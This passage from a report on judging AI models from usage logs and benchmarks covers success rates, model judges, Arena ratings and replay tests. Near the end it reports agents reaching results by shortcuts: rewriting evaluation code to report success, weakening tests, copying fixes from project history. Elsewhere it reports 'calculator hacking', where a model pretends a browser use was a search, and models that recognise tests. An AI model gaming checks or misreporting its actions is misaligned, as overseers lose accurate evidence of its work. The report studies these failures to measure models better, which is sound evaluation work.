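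Users also break up long jobs, particularly in chats. Suppose a job has four steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the whole job on its own only 41% of the time. If the user checks each step and asks for one retry when it fails, the success rate rises to 96% for each step and 85% for the job. The log then records a success on a long task that the model would fail more often than not on its own.

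Anthropic can't link separate API requests, so each record contains only one prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A record may therefore show one step of a repair without showing whether the repair worked. This may partly explain why average success was 49% in the API and 67% in chats.

The kinds of work also differ, since METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while people use chats for almost anything. Claude rated 61% of chats about developing and debugging software as successful, and 78% of those about managing everyday life. A single occupational task can also include both fixing one line and overhauling a whole program, and averaging the two hides how success changes with length.

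### Success and time as judged by a model

Nobody independently checked the results of these two million records. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a researcher's on a small set of chats whose users had submitted feedback, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They kept measures that were "directionally accurate", and found that a simple question about success matched human ratings better than a complicated one. Directional accuracy may be enough to show that success falls as tasks get longer, but finding the task length at which half of tasks succeed requires an accurate success rate. If a judge recognised every real success but also accepted 30% of failures, the measured success rate would be 50% when the true rate was 29%.

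METR (2026) found this kind of error when it tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. METR had GPT-5 estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. GPT-5 tended to count work as successful when the user left without complaining. Because it processed each session separately, it also missed cases where the user later undid the work or started again.

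METR checked GPT-5's estimates of how long tasks take humans against only 34 human estimates. The two sets correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5's estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three and were usually too long. In an earlier Anthropic test on software tickets, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated at only 0.46 to 0.48. If the estimated human times are twice as long as they should be, the time horizon calculated from them is also doubled.

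METR found that its staff completed these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. It regards this as a loose upper limit on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for optional work they would otherwise have skipped. METR did not estimate a time horizon from the transcripts, but it argues that they can reveal failures a benchmark misses, and that a single impressive success is real evidence of capability.

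### Extrapolating to 19 hours

The figure for chats is the least reliable of the three because it depends on a nearly flat line. Suppose the line passes through the average chat, with 3.1 hours of human time and 67% success. To reach 50% at 19 hours, it has to fall by about one percentage point per hour. If it fell by 1.5 points per hour, it would reach 50% at 14 hours, and if it fell by half a point, at 37 hours.

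The shape of the curve matters even more. A straight line that reaches 50% success at 19 hours passes through about 69% at one hour and 65% at five. METR's curve, drawn through those same two points, would not fall to 50% until roughly a thousand hours. Success rates on short tasks can't be used to locate the 50% point when they barely change with length, so this result doesn't mean that Claude could do a thousand-hour job.

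Anthropic fairly described the usage-based figure as an effective horizon that mixes the model's capability with users' behaviour. Its next reports, in March and June 2026, focus on other questions. To make the figure more useful for comparing models, an analyst would need to fit the curve to individual tasks, check a sample of the long tasks by hand, and report no horizon longer than the longest tasks in the data.

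### How long agents work before stopping

Duration looks like a simpler measure, because software records it automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

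If better models were the only cause, we would expect a jump with each release. The increase was smooth, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed. This is plausible, but the smooth curve is weaker evidence than it seems. The chart shows a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to adopt a new model, both of which would smooth out a jump.

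The duration of a run, like its number of steps, can rise or fall as models improve, because a better agent may finish the same repair sooner or keep making progress on a larger one. Running agents in parallel also shortens the wait without changing the amount of work, and one of Anthropic's faster modes produces output 2.5 times as fast as its standard mode.

The mix of users also affects turn length. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, around the time the number of Claude Code users doubled. If the newcomers contributed as many turns as existing users but none longer than 45 minutes, the share of turns over 45 minutes would fall from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. The 99.9th percentile would drop even though existing users and the models had not changed.

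Anthropic compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It notes that the two aren't directly comparable because METR's figure is based on how long tasks take people, while turn length is how long the agent works. An agent ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in half an hour. Yet Anthropic concludes from the two measures that people give models less independence than the models could handle. Turn lengths are poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true.

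Results from Anthropic's staff are a little more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude rated both how hard each task was and whether the task succeeded. Anthropic released new models during those months, but its staff also had time to get better at using them, so the doubling can't be credited to the models alone.

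### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks permission before every action, but users can let it approve its own actions. They can also interrupt it while it works.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Automatic approval and interruptions both become more common here as users gain experience. Anthropic explains that new users tend to check each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. A model that attracts experienced developers could therefore have a high interruption rate without making more mistakes, so it could be misleading to score automatic approval as a sign of a good model and interruptions as a sign of a bad one.

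The reasons for interrupting also vary. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they were stopping an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. An analyst would at least have to separate these cases before counting interruptions as evidence against a model.

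The number of messages is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat products, while the median Claude Code session for the same kind of output had one human prompt. Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, but they gave the model more freedom even in a comparison limited to Sonnet sessions.

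### Separating the user's skill from the model's

In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude rated the longer-standing users' conversations as successful about five percentage points more often. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about four when it also controlled for model, purpose and country.

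Differences in tasks therefore explain part of the advantage but not most of it. The rest may come from skill gained with practice. It may also arise because people who got poor results are more likely to have stopped using Claude, and so are missing from the data. Anthropic can't separate these explanations with a single week of conversations. Following the same people from their first session would help.

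Users also match models to tasks. Paying chat users chose Opus, the most capable class of model in the report, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. The preference for Opus on better-paid work was about twice as strong in the API. Because Opus gets more of the demanding work, a plain comparison of success rates would put it at a disadvantage against Sonnet.

The Anthropic study of expertise in Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's apparent knowledge of the task from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

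The study counts a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching code commit. It counts a session as "in trouble" if there is strong evidence of errors, repeated attempts or frustration.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
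| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Verified success in sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| Failed with no code written, in sessions in trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group of user. The differences are large enough to distort a model's score. If novices succeed 15% of the time and everyone else 30%, an increase in the share of novices from 10% to 40% would lower overall success from 28.5% to 24%, even if the model stayed the same.

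The study probably overstates the effect of expertise, though, because Claude rated the user and the outcome from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, the agent may correct the user more often, which makes the user look less knowledgeable. The listed controls also don't include the model, so experts may succeed more often partly because they choose stronger models. Rating users from their earlier sessions and comparing only users of the same model would avoid these problems.

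The definition of success affects the success rate even more than the user's knowledge does. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge, the rate is about 30% by the strict definition and over 90% by the loose one. In sessions that produced code, people in management had slightly higher verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that this may partly be because managers tend to say when they have received what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

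### Checking session labels against recorded code changes

Some of the labels in the expertise study can be checked without using another model, because Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code had recorded changes. This is a useful check on what kind of work a session involved, and any company with a coding product could repeat it.

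Code changes don't show that a session succeeded, since a broken fix changes code too. The figure also covers only sessions the classifier labeled as coding. To learn how many coding sessions the classifier missed, an analyst should also look for code changes in sessions with other labels. To check success, she could link a sample of sessions to what happened afterwards, such as whether the team merged the change and whether anyone reversed it within a month. Anthropic couldn't observe whether people went on to use the code, so its verified successes are still judgments about the session.

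### Corrections and complaints

Users' follow-up messages give some evidence of how good a response was. They may rephrase the request, point out an error or say thanks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled such reactions in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users mostly try out and compare models, while WildChat offered free access to people who agreed to share their chats. More than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

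A model's complaint rate depends on the length of its conversations. People often leave without replying when they are happy with the first answer, but also when they give up. Comparing complaints at the same turn of similar conversations would be fairer than counting all complaints, although it still wouldn't show why people left.

Praise is rare, and a score that rewarded it could favour models that comply with requests they should refuse. Liu and colleagues found users thanking the model for answering such requests, and many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than a random sample.

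Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. The human labellers agreed fairly well (kappa 0.70), so the task is not too vague to label consistently.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves marked the answers that disappointed them. Of the 824 user messages in 107 conversations, 17.8% followed a disappointing answer. The paper compares methods for identifying those messages by their average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best method reached 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 scored at most 26.1%.

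A small trained model did almost as well when given the answer before the user's message (32.0%) as when given the message itself (33.1%). Some other methods did better when they compared the message with the user's previous one, which could reveal a sudden change such as a one-word demand for something shorter. The dataset is too small to show which method is best, but all of them missed much of what users reported. A low complaint rate in a log is therefore weak evidence that users were satisfied.

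When users complain, they are often right. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

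In a repeat of the test using feedback from real conversations, the models again resolved more of the issues when they had the feedback (89% against 70% without it for Gemini 3 Flash). This result is less reliable because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors).

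Many complaints also concern taste or missing information. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. A model that screened the real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as applicable to everyone asking the same question. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them. Counting every correction as an error would make a model look worse when its users have unusual tastes or write vague requests.

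Corrections can still reveal faults that a model judge misses. For planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed both versions of the answer to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It preferred the corrected version in only 54.6% of cases. An analyst who uses a model to judge success should therefore show it the user's next message as well as the answer, and have people check cases where the model rates the answer a success but the user objects.

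## Comparing models fairly with randomised or replayed requests

A model can look good in usage logs because its users bring it easy work. Random assignment and replay both keep users' choice of model from biasing the comparison. Random assignment sends each request to a model picked at random. The user can still judge the answer and react to it, but the models face different requests, so it takes a lot of data to average out the chance differences between them. Replay gives every model a copy of the same logged request, which removes those differences, but no user is there to judge the answers, so evaluators need another way to score them.

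### Random assignment and paired votes

A company can compare two models in its own product by randomly assigning each new session to one of them. The two groups of sessions then start with similar users and tasks, so a lasting difference in corrections or accepted edits must come from the models. Each session should stay with one model, because a user's later messages depend on the earlier replies.

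The best-known public version is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a request, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one. The pairings are random and the models are anonymous, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote, according to *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024). *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports that the site had collected about 3.87 million comparisons by August 2025.

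To turn votes into ratings, the Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model a beats model b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)).

R_a and R_b are the ratings, which the method chooses to best fit all the votes at once. An ordinary Elo rating changes after each vote, so it depends on the order of the votes. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that the Arena's developers dropped Elo for that reason.

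In the 2025 data, GPT-3.5 had a rating of 1,224 and a version of GPT-4 had 1,314. Under the rating formula, this gap means voters should prefer GPT-4 about 63% of the time. Only the gap between ratings matters, so ratings can support claims about how models rank but not about their absolute level of capability. A vote between two bad answers counts as much as a vote between two good ones.

### How well benchmarks predict the votes

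Song and colleagues, who built the PACE method, cite two studies as evidence that benchmark scores can predict Arena ratings, but only one of them tests this. Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Project MPG*, combined about a dozen small benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.92 with Arena ratings, compared with 0.77 for MMLU, a much longer test of academic knowledge. When they correlated ranks instead, MMLU had the higher correlation.

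*Auto-Arena* (2024) made a similar comparison with nine models. The intervals below are approximate, and the model counts in Project MPG's two rows are inferred from its published p-values.

| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation with Arena | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score (Project MPG) | 13 | 0.69 | 0.22 to 0.90 |
| MMLU (Project MPG) | 12 | 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| MMLU (Auto-Arena) | 9 | 0.56 | −0.16 to 0.89 |
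| GPQA (Auto-Arena) | 9 | 0.37 | −0.39 to 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard (Auto-Arena) | 9 | 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.97 |

These samples are too small to say which benchmark predicts votes best. Arena-Hard has an advantage because many of its questions come from the Arena and a language model compares the answers in pairs, much as voters do. Even so, rankings based on language-model judges don't always match votes closely. The 2026 study of judges found an average Kendall's τ of 0.48 with the Arena, so about 74% of model pairs were in the same order.

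Benchmarks may predict people's ratings better for some kinds of request than for others. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of answers in many areas. Most correlations were high, but ratings for open-ended question answering were unrelated to the benchmarks, and ratings for safety tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. But the study covered only four models, and two random orderings of four models correlate at 0.8 or more one time in six.

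The other study that Song and colleagues cite, *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025), predicts a model's Arena rating from how consistently it judges other models' answers. In the study, 24 models judged pairs of answers written by other models. If a judge prefers model i to model j in a share p of their contests, its consistency for that pair is 1 − 4p(1 − p). A judge that always picks the same model scores 1, one that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that splits its choices evenly scores 0. The judges' average consistency correlated at 0.91 with their own Arena ratings.

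Most of that agreement comes from the wide range of model ability. Within the strongest group, the correlation was only 0.12. A judge could also be consistent without judging well, for example by always preferring longer answers. The result is still encouraging for usage logs, because it shows that a behavioural measure can separate weak models from strong ones without an answer key.

### Style, voters and selective submission

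Voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout even when its content is no better. So the Arena's operators added features such as length and the number of lists to the rating model, which estimates each feature's effect on votes and removes it. But if a better model writes longer answers because it covers more of what the user needs, removing the effect of length also removes some of the model's real advantage.

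The ranking also depends on who votes and what they ask about. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on coding and 45% of votes on casual questions. If a fifth of the votes are about coding, A wins 48% overall and ranks below B, but if four fifths are about coding, A wins 57% and ranks above it. The Arena publishes separate ratings for some languages and types of request, which helps a company whose users resemble one of those groups. But narrower groups have fewer votes, and reweighting can't add the judgment of people who never visit the site.

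Developers can also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one with the highest rating. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticises this practice and reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The Arena's operators replied that every developer is free to submit more models, which answers the complaint about unequal treatment but does not correct the inflated ratings. Rating the published version only on votes cast after it was chosen would remove this bias, but the developer would still have chosen the version that best suits Arena voters.

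### Replaying requests as users wrote them

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) replayed requests from K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientific work. It took the first message from each of 200 random sessions, word for word and with its attachments, and gave it to nine models in the same harness. It excluded 22 requests that at least one model refused or failed to complete, leaving 178 requests and 1,602 runs. The models lacked the scientific databases that the product provides, so some requests may have been harder to complete than in the original sessions.

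Real requests rarely come with a right answer, so three language models scored every run from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it. They could open the files each run produced. A score of 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. This table shows the average scores of the five best models.

| Model | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Qwen3.8 Max | Judge: Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
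| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.46 | 7.26 |

The three judges ranked all nine models similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.955 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). But much of that agreement comes from the four weakest models, which all three judges put in the same order. For the five models in the table, the other two judges gave identical rankings, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking correlates with theirs at only about 0.41. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored no model above 8, while the other two judges scored two models that high.

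GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges and also scored its own runs. It scored them 2.84 points above the average of the other models' runs, while the other judges scored them 2.01 points above it. The difference of 0.83 is about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 in the combined results, so the study doesn't establish which of the two is better. No person scored any of the runs, and agreement between the judges is evidence that the scores are reliable but doesn't show that they are valid.

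The trajectories from these runs also allow a fair test of log features, because every model received the same requests. Models that checked their own work more often generally scored higher. Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.9 checks per run, while Gemma 4 31B, one of the weakest models, averaged 0.58. The number of turns was less useful. Longer runs scored somewhat better when all runs were pooled, but within seven of the nine models, longer runs scored worse. Mehtiyev and Assunção found much the same reversal in coding agents.

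### Rebuilding requests so that a program can check them

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids judges by turning logged sessions into tasks with automatic checks. The sessions come from employees of one organisation who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in their ordinary work. For each chosen session, the researchers rebuilt the files the agent would have seen, rewrote the request to make sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. This produced 281 tasks from a pool of 76,155 sessions.

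The tasks match the original sessions closely in type, number of user turns, tools available and number of tool calls. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the largest difference was 0.045. But none of these features measures difficulty or vagueness. The researchers removed unclear requests and those without a checkable result, so the tasks are probably clearer than typical user requests.

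Fourteen models attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average success rate, at 65.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.0%. Lv and colleagues later built 34 more tasks from newer sessions, which give some idea of how well the ranking predicts performance on new tasks. The models' ranks on the two sets correlate at about 0.67, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from twelfth to fifth, but with only 34 new tasks, shifts like this could easily be due to chance.

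Automatic checks can be wrong. In one task, the agent had to stop an error message from revealing users' access tokens. Some runs made the right change but failed because they didn't print a required confirmation. People judged the outcome for all 281 tasks, but Lv and colleagues used those judgments to evaluate language-model judges, not the automatic checks. A judge given only the final answer agreed with people in 31.7% of cases (κ = 0.13), and one also given a record of the run agreed in 81.5% (κ = 0.75). The second judge also had the results of the automatic checks, so its higher agreement doesn't show how accurate the checks are by themselves. The difference between the judges does suggest that anyone using a model to score logs should give it more than the agent's closing message.

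Neither K-Bench nor RealClawBench reports a correlation with an established benchmark. They can't validate each other either, because Gemma 4 31B is the only model in both.

### Condensing a conversation into one task

K-Bench discards everything after the first message, although users often add important requirements later. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep those later requirements. A language model read coding conversations from LMSYS and WildChat, merged each user's requests into one instruction, and wrote a checklist of requirements phrased as yes-or-no questions. For a conversation about an electrical calculator, the questions included whether the program is in C++ and whether it asks for the voltage. A random sample of 1,000 conversations yielded 387 usable tasks with 2,851 requirements in total.

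Another model then judged whether each answer met the requirements. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed fairly well with experts (κ = 0.71). Its scores ranked models in exactly the same order as one version of BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark written by experts (rank correlation 1.00), but the comparison covered only six models, all fairly small. Arena-Hard's coding questions reached 0.94 on the same comparison, a difference of one swapped pair of adjacent models. Against a harder version of BigCodeBench, Conv-to-Bench reached 0.95 with eight models.

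Requirements that came from users' complaints and praise made up only 9% of the total, and including them did not consistently improve agreement with BigCodeBench. Some of those complaints are about the original model's mistakes, so they may be irrelevant to a new model. The merged instruction also gives the new model everything at the start, so the test can't measure whether the model would have asked a good question or recovered after a correction.

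### Deployment simulation

Another option is to keep the start of a conversation and replace only the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

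Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects lasting differences between categories. For instance, sexual content is always far more common than extremism. For the 27 published comparisons on disallowed content, the simulation's forecasts correlated with the later rates at about 0.89, compared with about 0.83 for the previous model's rates. In the main test, on GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change.

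The simulation was more useful when behaviour did change. For disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

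These forecasts estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, not the hardest task it can do. A low rate of dangerous answers may only mean that the model refuses to give them.

Models rarely identify replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage over benchmarks for measuring typical performance. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Benchmark results may therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

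### Why replay breaks down in long sessions

In the invented session at the start, the developer interrupted her agent at minute seven because it was rewriting a file she wanted left alone. A better model might never have touched that file. Her correction would then make no sense if replayed, and the log doesn't record what she would have typed instead.

The problem gets worse with every turn. If each reply from the new model has an 80% chance of leaving the user's next message unchanged, the logged messages still fit in only 33% of sessions after five turns and 11% after ten. Starting the new model halfway through a session avoids the mismatch, but it then inherits the old model's work, which may include a nearly finished repair or mistakes the new model would never have made.

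Continuing a conversation that another model began seems to have little effect on a model's conduct in a single reply. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and by GPT-5.4 itself. They estimate that with perfectly realistic software, the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the two models are closely related, and success on a long task depends much more on earlier steps than the tone of one reply does.

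Agents add a further difficulty because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues tested a language model that simulates the results of tool calls, with access to the original session and a matching copy of the code. When another model was shown a real and a simulated ending and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. They note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when a comparison is most interesting.

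A simulated user, like the customer in τ-Banking, can respond to whatever the new model does, but its reactions may not match a real person's. Random assignment is better for long sessions because a real person responds to the model's actual work.

| Design | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of whole sessions | Users matching models to tasks | Tasks nobody submits; the user's own contribution to success |
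| Anonymous paired votes | Users' choice of model; the model's reputation | Preference for certain styles; unrepresentative voters; selective submission |
| First requests replayed and scored by judges (K-Bench) | Differences between the models' requests | Judges' strictness and self-preference; no follow-up messages; no requests that any model refused |
| Rebuilt tasks with automatic checks (RealClawBench) | Differences between requests; judges' opinions | Only clear, checkable tasks; mistakes in the checks |
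| Conversations merged into one instruction (Conv-to-Bench) | Differences between requests; loss of later requirements | Errors in merging and judging; no interaction with the user |
| Next reply to a past conversation (deployment simulation) | Unrepresentative test prompts; most signs of being a test | The earlier model's influence; unrealistic tools; changes in use after release |

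## Explaining disagreements and deciding when to validate again

Suppose one of the software company's fifteen models ranks second on the log score and eleventh on the coding benchmark. Several mundane explanations are more likely than the logs measuring something the benchmark doesn't, and most are quicker to test. The analyst should check the records first, then the harness and effort setting, then shortcuts, then the mix of tasks. She should conclude that the two scores measure different constructs only if the gap remains after all these checks.

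Before explaining a disagreement between the two scores, an analyst should check whether it could be due to chance. If the gaps between the scores for fifteen models were pure chance, the largest would still exceed two standard deviations about half the time. A gap that reappears in a new month of logs and a second run of the benchmark is worth investigating.

### Checking the records

Logs can be wrong about what happened. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test system that checks the final state of the database instead of relying on an agent's claim of success. The equivalent for a coding product is to check whether a sample of accepted edits works.

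Logs can also be incomplete. According to the model card for OpenAI's Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated runs in one outside evaluation. A score that counted planning in those runs would penalise the model for a gap in the logging. Comparing the share of missing fields across models reveals this kind of fault.

The benchmark's records need the same scrutiny. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter on τ-Bench Airline, which has 50 tasks in which an agent handles a simulated airline customer. They scored 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time scores only 33% on this measure.

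They began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Two language models then examined the failed runs using a five-step rubric:

1. Confirm that the benchmark marked the run as a failure.
2. Check whether the agent followed the airline's written policy.
3. Check whether it did what the customer asked.
4. Look for an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or a request with several reasonable readings.
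5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent passed steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks by hand and judged 25 to be faulty. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

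The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. These tasks therefore roughly halved the typical score, which would invalidate a claim about the level of capability. But faulty tasks explain a disagreement about rank only when they affect some models more than others. Refusals can affect models unevenly in this way. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they had underestimated models' cybersecurity skills because some runs ended in refusals, which counted as failures.

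The corrected figure of 40.0% may be a little high, because a search that starts from failed tasks can also exclude some that are merely hard. A separate review by a team at Amazon agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, but the human reviewers considered 12 of them sound. Language models can find candidates for this kind of audit, but people still need to make the final decision.

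### Changing the harness and effort

If the records are sound, the next possible cause to check is the harness, the software around the model. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. A gap that large could easily move a model from eleventh place to second.

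Smaller faults matter too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Token budgets can also limit performance, because results on some cybersecurity tasks keep improving as agents use more tokens, up to 50 million. An agent that ran out of tokens halfway through a repair might have finished it with a larger budget.

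To test this explanation, the analyst can rerun the benchmark on the disputed model and a few others ranked near it, using the product's harness and usual effort setting. If the model moves up towards second place, the harness or the effort setting caused much of the gap, and she can change one at a time to find out which. The other models are needed because a better harness may help all of them equally, which would raise the scores without resolving the disagreement.

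### Looking for shortcuts

An agent can also reach the right result without doing the work the evaluator wanted to test. Agents on SWE-bench have found fixes by looking up a later version of the code in the project's history. Others have found answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts, or changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Similarly, an agent in a product may get an edit accepted by weakening the test the edit was supposed to pass.

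To show that a model took a shortcut, an analyst needs to find a step in the trajectory, such as a command that opens the project's history, and a later result that depends on it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting suspected shortcuts separately in successful and failed runs. If nearly all occur in failed runs, they can't have inflated the score much. The analyst can then block the shortcut and rerun the tasks to see whether the model can pass without it.

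Some people would object that an agent that finds an unexpected route to the goal has shown real capability, that evaluators shouldn't dictate its methods, and that separate tests can cover dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. A successful agent may fail after a small change in the harness or environment, and one that takes dangerous steps on the way to a right answer shouldn't be treated like one that reaches it safely.

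Their reply is convincing for predictions, because most real bugs don't already have a fix in the project's history. But the objection still partly holds when the shortcut would also be available at work. A developer whose agent finds an old fix on another branch will probably be pleased, so counting that as a failure would underrate the agent.

### Matching the task mix before blaming the construct

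The logged success rate may be higher than the benchmark score because users brought the model easier work. Suppose 80% of its logged sessions are small fixes, of which 85% succeed, and 20% are large changes, of which 40% succeed. Its overall success rate is 76%. If only 30% of the benchmark's tasks are small fixes, the same two rates would give an overall rate of 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 40% = 53.5%. A benchmark score of 55% would therefore agree well with the logs. If the score were 35%, the different mix of small fixes and large changes would explain only about half of the 41-point gap.

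Replaying the same logged requests to several models is a stronger test. If the disputed model then scores about the same as models with similar benchmark results, its high log score came largely from the kinds of tasks its users gave it.

If a gap remains after all these checks, the logs and the benchmark may well measure different constructs. The analyst still needs positive evidence of this, because she could otherwise mistake an error she hasn't found for a difference in constructs. She should say what the other quality is and predict where else it will show up. For example, the logs may partly reflect whether people can use the code, while the benchmark checks only whether it passes tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. If this difference explains the gap, maintainers who don't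 know which model wrote each fix should also prefer the disputed model's work.

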